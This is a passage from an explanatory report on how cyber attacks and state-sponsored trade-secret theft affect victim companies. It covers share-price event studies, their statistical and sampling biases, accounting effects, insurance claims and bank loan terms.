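State-sponsored attacks may also affect the shares of companies that sell protection against them. Between 2000 and 2020, the shares of 16 American companies that provide cybersecurity to the government and armed forces, including Lockheed Martin and Microsoft, moved more closely together in years when such attacks on American targets were more severe. There was no clear link for companies that sell mainly to private customers. The result doesn't show whether the contractors gained or lost value. Over the two decades, the attacks became more severe and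 the contractors' shares moved more closely together, so the link may reflect two unrelated trends.

### Event studies of trade-secret theft

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing one a federal crime in the United States, and prosecutions under it provide a much larger sample than the five thefts in the Council's study. In *Surprisingly Small*, Searle and Vivian (2021) searched the records of all 94 federal district courts for cases up to 2020 and found 103 in which the victim was a listed company with usable share prices.

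The average reaction was close to zero and not statistically significant. After adjustment for market movements, the CAR was between +0.17% and +0.28% over three days, between −0.05% and −0.15% over eleven, and no worse than −0.49% over 21. In 2001, Carr and Gorman had found a fall of 0.89% on the day of the news, but they had only 11 cases.

One reason for the weak reaction is that many of the stolen secrets were worth little compared with the companies that owned them. The geometric mean of the 87 available valuations, which gives less weight to a few huge claims than an ordinary average, was $2.7 million. General Electric, DuPont and Microsoft, which appear in the sample several times, could lose that much without a noticeable effect on their shares. In addition, most of the accused were insiders rather than hackers. Investors also learn from the news of a prosecution that the authorities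 have caught a suspect, sometimes before the secret reached anyone who could use it.

The averages were worse in the more serious cases. Searle and Vivian found an eleven-day CAR of about −2.4% for the most valuable third of secrets, those worth at least $12 million, and +0.8% for the rest. When the thief came from outside the company, the CAR was −2.3%. In the seven cases where a company was among the accused, the CAR was between −6.3% and −7.2%, depending on the model, close to the Council's figure for theft of intellectual property. A company that steals a secret is usually a competitor with the factories and customers to use it.

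One of these seven victims, American Superconductor, had a CAR of about −15%. Without it, the group's average would be roughly −5% to −6%, which is still large but based on six cases.

Searle and Vivian also built a severity index that gives a case one point each for a corporate defendant, an outside thief, a valuable secret and a parallel civil lawsuit. Losses grew from almost nothing for cases scoring one to between 6% and 10% for cases scoring three or four. The trend is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the index uses the four characteristics that had shown the largest differences in the same data and omits four others that had shown little difference.

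Individual cases also show that other news can easily outweigh the effect. Apple was the victim in two prosecutions over its self-driving car research. Its eleven-day CAR was −0.13% around the first, in July 2018, and +6.32% around the second, in January 2019, when the shares were recovering from a warning about weak iPhone sales. Volkswagen had a CAR of −5.4% around a case in April 2015 that received very little press coverage, so the theft probably doesn't explain most of that fall.

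Investors do seem to care whether a company can keep exclusive use of its trade secrets. *Economic Outcomes of Corporate Espionage* examined 137 trade-secret lawsuits and found that share prices rose around favourable court decisions and fell around unfavourable ones. A court ruling settles whether the company can stop others from using the secret, which an arrest often does not.

### Stolen know-how that reached a competitor

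American Superconductor made technology for wind turbines, and a Chinese manufacturer, Sinovel, accounted for about three-quarters of its sales. Sinovel paid an American Superconductor employee for source code that would let it run its turbines without the company's help. By March 2011 Sinovel owed American Superconductor $100 million and had contracted to buy another $700 million of goods and services. In April Sinovel stopped accepting shipments.

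The theft became public in September 2011. Searle and Vivian measured a CAR of −22% over five days and −15% over eleven. Much of the fall in the share price had come in April, when investors learned that the company's largest customer had stopped buying. They did not yet know about the stolen code. American prosecutors later blamed the theft for the loss of almost 700 jobs and more than $1 billion in shareholder value. An event study centred on September captures only part of that loss in value. The shares had still not regained their early 2011 price a decade later.

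The $1 billion includes the loss of a customer that owed the company large sums and whose relationship with it was already deteriorating, so it doesn't measure the value of the code alone. Few companies depend so heavily on one buyer, and even fewer have a buyer that can replace them by stealing their product.

Between May and September 2012, hackers broke into SolarWorld, a German maker of solar panels, about 13 times and stole thousands of emails and files from seven executives. They took technical knowledge as well as business information on cash flow, production costs and the legal strategy for SolarWorld's trade cases against Chinese manufacturers. A competitor could use the cash-flow figures to work out how long SolarWorld would survive a shock such as a price war.

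In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese nationals with hacking SolarWorld's American subsidiaries and other targets. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, SolarWorld's cumulative abnormal return over the next seven trading days was −35%, a loss of €178 million. The fall is not quite statistically significant (t-statistic of −1.9) because SolarWorld's shares were so volatile.

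SolarWorld filed for insolvency in May 2017. It testified that Chinese manufacturers had used its stolen research to speed up their own production. But before the theft became public, it had already accused the same industry of selling panels below a fair price, and that competition could have bankrupted it even without the theft.

### Losses that begin before the announcement

American Superconductor lost its main customer months before investors learned of the theft, and such delays seem to be common. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) collected 164 cases of foreign espionage against companies in the United States between 1995 and 2024. The cases are prosecutions and cyber intrusions, excluding breaches in which the intruders took only customer data. China was the beneficiary in about four-fifths of them. The median time from the start of the theft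 to its public announcement was 2.2 years.

Within five years of the start of a successful theft, victims' revenue was about 40% lower than would be expected from the revenues of untargeted companies in the same narrow industry. Their spending on research and development fell by a similar amount, though more gradually.

The main check compares successful thefts with 38 failed attempts. If espionage merely tended to target companies that were about to decline, revenue should fall after both. In one failed attempt, a technical director at the paint company Valspar copied trade secrets onto a portable drive before leaving for a rival, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. Averaged over all the years after the theft began, revenue was about 24% lower after successful thefts and 5% lower after failed ones. The 5% drop is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the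 difference between the two drops is significant.

Some doubt remains because the companies that lost their secrets may have been worse managed to begin with. Kao and Tadepalli found no significant differences between the two groups beforehand, but could not observe everything. Their sample also includes only thefts that somebody detected and made public, which are probably more serious than most. The fall in revenue came entirely from thefts with above-median claimed damages.

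Share prices followed the same pattern as revenues. Victims' shares lost roughly 20% to 30% in the two years after the theft began, usually before the public knew about it. Investors could see that sales were disappointing without knowing about a theft. After the announcement, the shares fell by about another 4% within a week, though this estimate is noisy, and by about 20% over the following two years.

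As with other long-run estimates, small errors in the benchmark could explain part of these losses, particularly because victims tend to be industry leaders with strong past performance. Shares rose at companies where the attempted theft failed, which is evidence against this explanation, although that estimate is also very noisy. The revenue results are stronger evidence that successful theft does lasting harm, because they don't depend on a model of share returns.

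The evidence is less clear on which industries suffer most. Kao and Tadepalli found larger revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, perhaps because a stolen technology stays useful for longer there. Searle and Vivian found worse share-price reactions at companies that spend at least 10% of their sales on research, although the difference is significant in only some of their tests.

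If the estimates are roughly right, the 4% fall in the week of the announcement is a small part of the private cost. The owners also bear the rest, but managers may not connect it with security. In the earnings call transcripts that Kao and Tadepalli read, executives and analysts tended not to discuss the espionage even after it was public. A company that blames its falling sales on ordinary competition has less reason to spend on preventing the next theft.

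### Whether blaming a state helps or hurts the victim

A company hacked by an intelligence service can argue that no reasonable security would have kept the attackers out. If customers, courts and investors accept this, blaming a state should reduce the fall in its stock price. But states tend to be more patient and skilled than criminals and often look for a company's most valuable secrets. Investors might therefore take a state's involvement as a sign that the intruders stayed longer and took more than the company has admitted.

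The averages give neither idea much support. The 14 incidents in the Council's state category had slightly larger losses than the sample as a whole, but they are too few and too oddly selected to show that state involvement makes losses larger. Searle and Vivian compared 53 cases in which a foreign party stood to benefit with the domestic cases. The eleven-day CARs were −0.30% for the foreign cases and +0.24% for the domestic ones with one model, and −0.13% and −0.14% with another. Neither difference is statistically significant. A foreign beneficiary is often a private company, so the comparison tests the effect of state involvement only indirectly.

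Shares in Equifax and SolarWinds fell sharply long before the US government formally blamed a state for the attacks, though the press had blamed Russia for the SolarWinds attack at once. F5 said its attacker was a state in its first disclosure, and its shares still fell sharply, so any excuse this gave the company was not enough to prevent a large loss.

Isolating the effect of attribution would require an attribution that arrived with no other news. SolarWorld's case can't isolate it because the indictment also made the theft widely known. The Council did not report share prices for Alcoa and United States Steel, which the same indictment named among the victims. With those prices, one could have checked whether investors marked down every company that a state had hacked or only one that was already fragile.

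Blaming a state may have little effect on the stock price, or investors may blame the company less but worry more about the attack, with the two reactions roughly canceling out. A company can't expect a much smaller stock loss just because its attacker worked for a government. Shareholders have more to fear from the theft of something the business depends on, especially if a competitor can use it.

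## How far event studies can be trusted as a measure of private cost

The espionage victims that Kao and Tadepalli studied lost much of their value before anyone announced a theft, and an event study of the announcement would miss that earlier loss. Some errors in event studies push the estimates in one direction, and collecting more breaches of the same kind doesn't remove them. Chance errors shrink as the sample grows, but many samples are too small to detect losses of the size researchers expect.

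### Breaches that companies keep quiet

An event study can include only breaches that become public. To examine what this leaves out, Amir, Levi and Livne divided attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015 into those that the company disclosed and those that it withheld but outsiders later discovered. They summarize the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

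| Type of attack | Average change in share value over three days | Over one month |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | −0.3% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then discovered by outsiders | −1.5% | −3.56% |

Part of the larger fall may reflect investors punishing the concealment, since those who catch managers hiding one problem will suspect others. But the withheld attacks were also worse by two measures that don't depend on share prices: the companies' own damage estimates, and an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. Samples of disclosed breaches therefore probably understate the average private cost. If companies withheld one attack for every three they disclosed, the three-day average across all attacks would be −0.6%, twice the figure for disclosed attacks alone.

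Event studies measure share-price reactions, so they miss attacks that never become public, even though a company whose designs were stolen could lose sales for years.

Thefts by governments are especially likely to stay hidden. The Council of Economic Advisers noted that companies often fail to notice them. It also found that by April 2017, 48 American states had laws requiring organizations to notify people whose personal information had been exposed. Such laws do not require a company to notify customers when it loses only source code or designs.

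### News that leaks before the announcement

If people who know about a breach sell shares before it is announced, part of the price fall may come before the event window opens, and the measured cost will be too small. Lin, Sapp, Ulmer and Parsa looked for such selling by company insiders (*Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They measured an average five-day loss of 1.44% around 258 announcements from 2011 to 2016. They then collected insiders' share sales in the three months before each announcement and excluded routine sales, those by people who had sold in the same calendar month for three years.

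The 807 non-routine sales saved 170 insiders an average of $35,017 per breach. Selling clustered between 65 and 48 days before the announcement. Lin and his co-authors stress that their method can't establish why any particular person sold. The sums are also small. To save $35,000 when a share falls by 1.44%, an insider must sell about $2.4 million of stock, which would hardly move a large company's share price.

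Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of the attack, and less where state law clearly required managers to report it. Executives at competitors also seem to profit. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Profiting from Rival Firms’ Cyberattacks* (2023), insiders at rival companies who traded before the victim's disclosure earned 4.5% more over 180 days than those who traded after it.

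Outside investors can bet on a fall in a company's share price by buying put options, which give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Mitts and Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, compared about 50 breached companies with similar companies in the same industries over the two months before disclosure. The breached companies had more put options outstanding, by 0.36 to 0.75 log points depending on the matching method. Trading volume in those options was also higher, by 0.53 to 1.28 log points, though the lower estimates were not statistically significant.

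Mitts and Talley describe their largest estimates as increases of roughly 15% and 79%, but they calculate these figures by dividing a difference in logarithms by an average logarithm. The usual conversion gives ranges of about 43% to 112% more options outstanding and 70% to 260% more volume. These effects are large, but about 50 cases are too few to estimate their size precisely, and the data don't show who was trading. Piccotti and Wang (2019), in *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets*, found similar signs starting about nine months and three months before announcements.

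None of this shows how far share prices fell before disclosure. Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, tried to measure this by monitoring hidden websites where criminals offer stolen data for sale. For 81 breaches at companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, they dated each breach by the first sustained jump in such offers, which came 29 weeks before disclosure on average. Shares fell by 5.25% in the five weeks after the jump. They fell by only 0.75% after disclosure, which was not statistically significant.

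Brau and his co-authors also found 245 "shadow breaches", in which offers jumped in the same way but the company disclosed no breach in the year before or after. Shares fell by 3.53% in the five weeks after these shadow breaches began.

If these results are right, studies of disclosure dates miss nearly all of the loss. But an offer of data doesn't prove a breach, since some sellers advertise old or nonexistent files. One intrusion can also produce offers for many companies. The breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer product, exposed data from 30 companies on the exchange, and price falls with the same cause and date provide much less evidence than the same number of separate ones. The signs of informed trading were also faint for a 5% price fall, since the estimated probability that someone was trading on private information rose by only about 2% of its usual level.

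Maréchal and colleagues found that shares rose in the five days before the news, which is no sign of a leak. But any selling several months earlier would fall outside that window. Leaks almost certainly make the measured cost too small, but the missing part could be anything from a small fraction to most of the loss.

Researchers can't always correct for this by going back to the date the company says it discovered the breach. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* (Lin and She, 2025) reports a spike in insider sales in the ten days before that date, which suggests that some companies knew earlier than they admitted.

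### Risk that is already in the price

Investors know that any company might suffer a breach, and the share price allows for it. Suppose they think there is a probability p that a company has had a breach that would reduce its value by L. The price is already lower by p × L, and the announcement removes only the remainder:

measured fall = (1 − p) × L

If investors already see a 2% chance that an attack has happened, the announcement reveals 98% of the loss, so the measured fall in share price understates the loss only negligibly. The error becomes serious when rumours have already spread. Amir, Levi and Livne estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened. At that level of suspicion, a measured fall of 0.3% would mean a full loss of 0.5%.

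Weak security can also lower a share price without any breach. Maréchal and colleagues cite four studies which found that investors demand somewhat higher returns from companies more exposed to cyber risk, which means they pay less for the shares today. Shareholders bear this cost every year and can reduce it by improving security, but event studies do not measure it.

Investors can also learn from a breach announcement that a company's security is worse than they thought. The share price then falls by more than the cost of the breach because investors expect more breaches. The drop overstates the cost of that breach, but the extra loss still gives the company a reason to invest in security.

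### Which companies and breaches researchers study

Event studies can't cover unlisted companies, which have no share price, and researchers often leave out small listed ones. Maréchal and colleagues excluded companies worth less than $300 million. Of the incidents the Council of Economic Advisers sorted by company size, 48% were at companies large enough to rank in the top tenth of the New York Stock Exchange. A theft that ruins one product may barely affect a company with fifty products, so averages from such samples probably understate the percentage loss at a company that depends on a single product.

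The Council's figures support this only in part. Losses averaged 0.89% in the largest tenth of companies, 1.12% in the second tenth and 1.72% in the third. But the companies in the bottom seven-tenths had less negative returns. The Council suggests that the attacks on them may have been milder, insurance may have covered more of the cost, or their shareholders, who are more often private individuals, may have taken longer than seven days to react.

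Choosing cases from press coverage biases the estimates the other way. The Council took its cases from a newsfeed for professional investors and acknowledged that they may have been worse than breaches the business press did not cover. Many disclosures attract little attention. Of 215 breaches that Brau and colleagues traced, 127 first appeared in reports to state attorneys general and only 44 in SEC filings. A sample drawn from headlines will miss many little-noticed breaches, most of them probably minor, and so overstate the cost of an average breach.

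The opposite effects of secrecy and press coverage don't cancel in any predictable way. A sample of breaches drawn from news headlines omits both the trivial ones and the serious ones that companies hid, and nobody knows in what proportions.

### Other news on the same days

Unrelated news mostly adds noise, because it is as likely to be good as bad, but it biases the estimates if companies choose when to announce. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* tested this for American breaches between 2008 and 2018, using the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how much news there was each day. Companies announced 4.44% more breaches on days when the news was predictably busier by one standard deviation. The median loss was $347 million on a day with an average amount of news and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier.

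The study suggests that this timing might explain why earlier results conflict, but the timing can't explain much of the low average loss. If 4.44% of announcements moved from an average day to a busy one, and each lost $262 million less as a result, the average loss would fall by about $12 million. The bias is probably larger for the worst cases, because the study found more strategic timing among severe breaches and those with internal causes.

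A small share-price reaction on a busy news day understates the private cost only if investors catch up later. Investors may also overreact on quiet days. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found a short-lived fall in share prices after companies' first publicly disclosed hacks and used Google searches to link it to a burst of investor attention. To the extent that prices recover when the attention fades, a short event window overstates the private cost.

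Dropping cases that coincide with other news can also discard evidence of the harm a breach caused. The Council removed breaches announced close to quarterly earnings, but companies often reveal the effect on sales in their earnings reports, as F5 did.

### The average loss and the typical loss

The Council's average loss of $498 million is a better guide to how much to spend on security than its median of $15 million. The median is a better estimate of what the next breach will cost, and managers who have seen only ordinary breaches may plan for a loss of that size.

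Small samples usually miss rare, disastrous breaches. Suppose one breach in 200 destroys 60% of a company's value and the others cost 0.3%. The true average is 0.6%. A study of 45 breaches has an 80% chance of containing no disaster, and would then find an average of about 0.3%. If it contains one, it would find about 1.6%. So most studies would report about half the true cost, and a few would report nearly three times the true cost.

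A random movement in a giant company's shares can also distort a dollar average by outweighing the losses at all the other companies. If abnormal returns vary by 2% a day, the eight-day return on a company worth $65 billion, the Council's average, has a standard deviation of about $3.7 billion. Over 290 incidents, the standard error of the average loss would be about $216 million even if every company were that size. Since some were far larger, the true standard error is higher, and the average loss of $498 million might not be distinguishable from zero.

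### When standard errors are too small

Researchers often estimate the standard error from the quiet months before the event, but shares tend to be more volatile when there is important news. If the daily standard deviation is 2% in normal times and 3% around a breach, the correct standard error is 1.5 times the researcher's estimate. A t-statistic of −2.4 should then be −1.6, which could easily arise by chance.

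The usual correction first divides each company's abnormal return by that share's normal volatility, so that a few erratic shares don't dominate. It then calculates the standard error from the spread of these scaled returns across companies during the event windows.

Clustering is a separate problem. If two software companies report breaches in the same week and all software shares fall, the sample contains two losses but only one piece of evidence. To allow for this, researchers multiply the standard error by

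√(1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. Even a tiny correlation matters when there are many companies. Maréchal and colleagues found an r of 0.012 among theirs. With 48 companies, this raises the standard error by about 25%.

They applied both corrections to their three-day averages.

| Benchmark | Incidents | Average CAR | t-statistic before | t-statistic after both |
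|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share's own average return | 167 | −0.89% | −1.95 | −0.16 |
| Three-factor model | 167 | −0.74% | −1.86 | −0.70 |
| Three-factor model, 48 companies with full data | 126 | −0.84% | −2.58 | −1.23 |

The corrections reduce confidence in the averages but do not change them. A loss of 0.8% is still the best estimate from these incidents, but the data are also compatible with no loss. The evidence was weak even before the corrections. The study describes its uncorrected results as significant well below the 1% level, but the first two t-statistics in the table fall just short of the usual 5% threshold.

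The clustering correction may be too severe. The formula suits events that affect many companies on the same day, such as a new law covering a whole industry. These 126 incidents were spread over almost nine years, so few of the three-day windows can have overlapped. Removing the correction from the last row gives a t-statistic of roughly −1.5, or −1.9 if n counts incidents rather than companies. Neither reaches the 5% threshold, so the higher volatility around breaches is enough on its own to remove the significance.

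Data breaches and healthcare companies still stood out in the study, with losses of 1.3% and 5.2% respectively, but neither result is firmly established. The data-breach result has a t-statistic of −1.9 in the full sample and −2.1 in the smaller one, but data breaches were one of 11 types of incident tested together. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. Earlier studies also found larger losses when intruders took confidential data, which makes the finding more credible than that calculation alone suggests.

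The 5.2% figure for healthcare is much less reliable. Its t-statistic is −1.6, and the estimate for the sector as a whole turns positive in the smaller sample. The result for the sector was significant in a simpler version of the test, which Maréchal and colleagues mention but don't report in full. Health records may well be unusually costly to lose, but the 5.2% estimate is too uncertain to use for planning.

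### How many breaches a study needs

If abnormal returns are independent and have the same standard deviation each day, then

standard error = daily standard deviation × √(days in the event window) ÷ √(number of breaches)

With a daily standard deviation of 2% and the Council's eight-day window, one company's CAR has a standard deviation of 2% × √8, or about 5.7%. For all 290 incidents, this gives a standard error of 0.33 percentage points and a t-statistic of −2.4, almost the same as the −2.35 the Council reported. The assumption of 2% a day is therefore about right for this sample and can be applied to the smaller categories.

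| Council category | Incidents | Average CAR | Estimated standard error | Estimated t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 290 | −0.8% | 0.33 points | −2.4 |
| Headline names a state | 14 | −1.11% | 1.5 points | −0.7 |
| Theft of intellectual property | 5 | −6.32% | 2.5 points | −2.5 |

For the 14 incidents whose headlines name a state, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 2%, so we can't tell from this estimate whether investors react to such attacks.

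The average for stolen intellectual property passes the usual test of statistical significance but is suggestive at most. It is the most extreme of seven categories, and if none of the seven had any effect, the chance of a t-statistic that large in at least one would be about one in twelve. The calculation also depends on the five victims being no more volatile than other companies. SolarWorld's 35% fall had a t-statistic of only −1.9, which implies a standard error of 18 points for that company. If just one of the five was as volatile as SolarWorld, the standard error for the group would rise from 2.5 to 4.3 points and the t-statistic would shrink to −1.5.

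The same formula shows how large a sample has to be. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four studies in five would find it significant. This requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. To detect a loss of 0.5% over three days, the number of breaches must be

(2.8 × 2% × √3 ÷ 0.5%)² ≈ 375

If volatility is 50% higher around breaches, the required sample rises to about 850. The European study by Ford and colleagues and the ransomware study by Gurjar and colleagues each had 44 cases in their main three-day averages, so they could detect only losses of about 1.5% or more with the same reliability. Their findings of no significant loss are therefore compatible with a typical loss of 0.5%. The Council would have needed about 200 state-attributed attacks, instead of 14, to detect a loss of 1.11% over eight days.

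Low power also makes the published record look more consistent than it should. Mitts and Talley cite a 2016 review in which 20 of 25 studies of breached companies found a significant fall. If the true loss were 0.5% and each study had 100 breaches and a three-day window, only about 30% of studies should find one. Either the losses in those studies were larger than 0.5%, or some of the standard errors were too small, or researchers and journals were less likely to publish studies that found no significant fall. Selective publication also exaggerates the effect. A study of that size reaches significance only if it measures a loss of at least 0.68%, so every significant result would overstate a true loss of 0.5% by more than a third.

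### Which way the errors run for thefts by states

For ordinary breaches, some errors overstate the private cost and others understate it, and no study has measured all of them in one sample. For secret thefts by states, more of the errors understate the cost, mainly because a theft may never become public and can start to affect sales long before an announcement. The judgments in the last column are inferences from how such thefts work, because too few have become public to test them.

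| Source of error | Effect on the measured private cost | Importance for a secret theft by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected or withheld breaches | Too small, because withheld attacks are worse on average | Greater: a spy has reason to stay hidden, and notification laws rarely apply |
| Losses before the announcement | Too small | Greater if a competitor uses the secret; less from criminal sales, because a state may never offer the data to anyone |
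| Risk already in the price | Usually slightly too small; more so when investors suspect a breach | Greater for companies that investors already regard as targets |
| Samples of large, diversified companies | Too small for a company with one main product | Greater: the stolen secret may be that product |
| Other news on the same days | Mostly noise; too small if the company picks a busy day | Greater: an indictment or government warning often arrives with the news |
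| Bursts of investor attention | Too large if the price later recovers | Unclear |
| Press coverage of serious breaches | Too large for an average breach | Greater: the thefts that become public are probably the most serious |
| A few extreme losses | Small samples usually give too low an average, and occasionally one far too high | Greater: most secrets are worth little to a large company, but a few are vital |
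| Higher volatility around the news | No change in the estimate, but too much confidence in it | Greater: there are few cases, and some victims' shares are very volatile |
| Clustered events | No change in the estimate, but too much confidence in it | Greater: one indictment can name several victims on the same day |
| Selective publication | Too large | Probably less: the main study of trade-secret theft reported an average close to zero |

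## What company accounts and lenders show after a breach

Share prices reflect what investors expect a breach to cost. Company accounts record what the company then spent, owed and earned, so they provide a separate test of those expectations that doesn't depend on whether the news leaked early or investors panicked. But accounts rarely list a breach separately, and a company's sales and debts change for many other reasons over the same months.

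### The accounts of 338 companies

In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) studied 338 incidents at listed American companies from 2014 to early 2025. They paired each attacked company with another in the same industry that had similar assets and profits, and followed both from four quarters before disclosure to four quarters after. They had started with 484 incidents, but dropped 116 for lack of quarterly filings and 30 for lack of a good match.

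Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose an attacked company's liabilities (everything it owes) grow from $2 billion to $2.2 billion, while those of its match grow from $2 billion to $2.06 billion. Growth of 10% minus growth of 3% leaves 7 percentage points, which is the estimated effect of the attack. The subtraction removes anything that affected both companies, as the control groups do in year-long share-price studies. The estimate is right only if the two companies' liabilities would have grown at the same rate without the attack.

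Two quarters after disclosure, the attacked companies' liabilities were about 6.9% higher and their total assets 5.3% higher than the comparison would predict. Overheads were about 7.1% higher, or $35 million a quarter for a company that normally spends $500 million. Mutallimov and colleagues call the effects persistent, but by the fourth quarter the estimate for liabilities had fallen to 3.6%, which is not statistically significant, and the estimate for overheads to 5.6%, which is significant only at the 10% level.

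These averages combine 178 data breaches, 139 ransomware attacks and 21 other incidents. The two main types look very different three quarters after disclosure:

| Change relative to matched companies | Data breaches | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities | +12.9% | −2.3% (not significant) |
| Total assets | +6.7% | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Money owed by customers | +18.9% | −11.4% |
| Inventory | +13.9% | +2.2% (not significant) |
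| Research and development | +12.9% | −1.0% (not significant) |

Operating income held steady after data breaches but fell after ransomware attacks. Mutallimov and colleagues conclude that companies respond to a data breach by borrowing to repair and upgrade their systems, while a ransomware attack interrupts the business and reduces its earnings.

Companies' assets and liabilities both rise after a data breach, so the extra liabilities are not an equal loss to the owners. For a company of the sample's median size, with $5.8 billion of assets and $2.6 billion of liabilities, the estimates imply about $330 million more in liabilities and $390 million more in assets, which would leave the owners' equity on paper little changed.

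The breaches also probably didn't cause all of this growth. Repairing a network doesn't require more inventory, and customers owe a company more when it sells more. The breached companies may already have been growing faster than their matches, since the matching accounted for size and profit but not growth. Over the three quarters before the baseline adjustment for the breach begins, their assets grew by roughly 15% more than their matches' did, although that estimate is too noisy to be statistically significant.

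The profit estimates are much less precise. Income can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so Mutallimov and colleagues used a substitute:

asinh(y) = log(y + √(y² + 1))

On this scale, ransomware lowered operating income by 5.1 after three quarters and 4.8 after four. These numbers can't be read as percentages. If the underlying figures are in dollars, a company that goes from a quarterly profit of $40 million, about the sample's median, to a loss of $40 million falls by 36. An average fall of 5.1 could therefore mean that 14% of the companies had that reversal and the rest had no change. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 9.4, which would correspond to between 2% and 26% of companies.

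Two quarters after a ransomware attack, income before tax was 7.1 units lower than in the last quarter before the attack, again relative to the matched companies. But it was also 4.7 units lower two quarters before the attack, when ransomware can't have been the cause. This earlier difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that the baseline quarter was unusually good.

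The timing is also odd, because a company that can't sell for three weeks should show the loss in that quarter's accounts, yet the significant falls came two to four quarters later. Mutallimov and colleagues cite research on banks that found an average of 184 days between discovering an incident and recognizing it in the books. That delay explains late legal and repair costs better than it explains late lost sales.

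After an attack, the share of attacked companies with usable balance-sheet figures fell by about five percentage points more than the share of matched companies, because some attacked companies missed or delayed their filings. If those companies were the worst hit, the balance-sheet estimates are too low.

The contrast between the two types of attack is better supported than either profit estimate alone. The gap in liabilities after four quarters is about three times its standard error, if the two groups are independent. The gap in operating income is about 2.1 times its standard error after three quarters and 1.6 times after four.

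### What a typical incident costs

Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, used an insurance-data company's database of 12,000 cyber incidents to estimate what they cost companies. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the typical cost of an incident at about $200,000, roughly a typical company's annual budget for information security. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. Romanosky told eWEEK that retailers lose 1.3% of revenue to missing stock and 0.9% to online fraud (*RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches*).

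The costs include investigation, notifying customers, credit monitoring and legal action. Romanosky concluded that businesses lack a strong incentive to spend more on security, and suggested that they might already be spending the right amount. The conclusion about incentives follows from the figures, but the suggestion about spending would follow only if companies bore the whole cost of their breaches, and the $200,000 leaves out what customers and their banks lose.

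Insurance claims give similar figures for more recent years. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined American claims for incidents between 2019 and October 2025 and found a median loss of $83,000 among claims that led to a payment or a reserve. At companies with more than $250 million in revenue, the median was about $283,000, and one claim in forty exceeded $22 million. These figures are minimums because insurers don't record uninsured losses or damage to reputation.

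Romanosky called the average cost of a breach "very misleading" in an interview with NetDiligence (2015), because a few breaches cost hundreds of millions of dollars and most firms lose very little. But a security budget still has to allow for the expensive ones.

### Credit ratings and bank loans

Lenders have reason to examine a breached company closely because they lose money if it can't repay. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost customers' financial information with similar companies over the three years before and after the attack. The breached companies' Standard & Poor's credit ratings fell by an average of 0.325 notches, equivalent to about one company in three dropping one notch, such as from A to A−. Their equity fell by 3.8 percentage points as a share of assets, which fits the rise in liabilities that Mutallimov and colleagues found.

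Annual sales growth was 3.2 percentage points lower after a breach, mostly at large companies and retailers. The estimates for credit ratings and sales growth are significant only at the 10% level. Kamiya and colleagues found no significant change in return on assets or cash flow across the whole sample.

Huang and Wang (2021), in *Do Banks Price Firms' Data Breaches?*, studied 1,081 bank loans to breached companies and similar unbreached ones. They measured the loan spread, the interest a borrower pays above a standard market rate. In the year after a breach, spreads rose by 22.1%, or about 0.4 percentage points. On the average loan of $923 million, that is $3.68 million a year in extra interest. The average loan ran for about four and a half years, so a company that borrowed at the higher rate and kept the loan to the end would pay roughly $17 million extra.

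The increase in spreads was no longer significant from the second year on, so a company could avoid most of the cost by not borrowing for a year. Other terms stayed tighter for longer. Banks were about 11 percentage points more likely to require collateral in the first year and 10 points more likely after that. Loans had previously averaged about three covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on further borrowing, and banks added nearly one more.

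The average probably understates the penalty for hacking. Only 38 of the 139 breaches in the sample involved hacking or malware, while 43 involved a lost or stolen portable device. Spreads rose by about 27% more after criminal breaches than after other types. Companies that took more remedial action, such as hiring outside investigators, got better terms.

Binfare (2020) found a similar effect, with spreads 15% to 20% larger for companies breached between 2005 and 2015. The two studies cover nearly the same years, so they are not fully independent evidence.

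Banks may give less weight to weak security before a breach. In *Pricing cyber risks in credit markets*, Choi, Degryse and Smedts examined 5,957 American loans made between 2012 and 2018, measuring cyber risk from what companies wrote in their annual reports. When a borrower's cyber risk rose by one standard deviation, its loan spread rose by 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points. Only lenders that had discussed their own cyber risk with investors responded this way, and lenders did not charge more to companies that were persistently riskier. Cyber insurance did not lower the spread. A borrower whose security has always been poor therefore seems to pay little extra interest for it before a breach.

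### Whether shareholders demand higher returns

Investors also seem to demand higher returns from companies more exposed to cyber risk, but researchers disagree about how large this premium is.

In *Cybersecurity Risk* (2020), Florackis, Louca and colleagues measured each company's exposure by comparing the wording of its risk disclosures with those of companies that hackers had recently attacked. Companies whose wording was more similar were more likely to be attacked later. Returns were up to 8.3% a year higher for the most exposed group than for the least exposed. But the exposed shares did badly on days when internet searches showed more concern about cybersecurity, and around the disclosure of the SolarWinds attack. This pattern is consistent with investors earning higher returns for bearing the risk.

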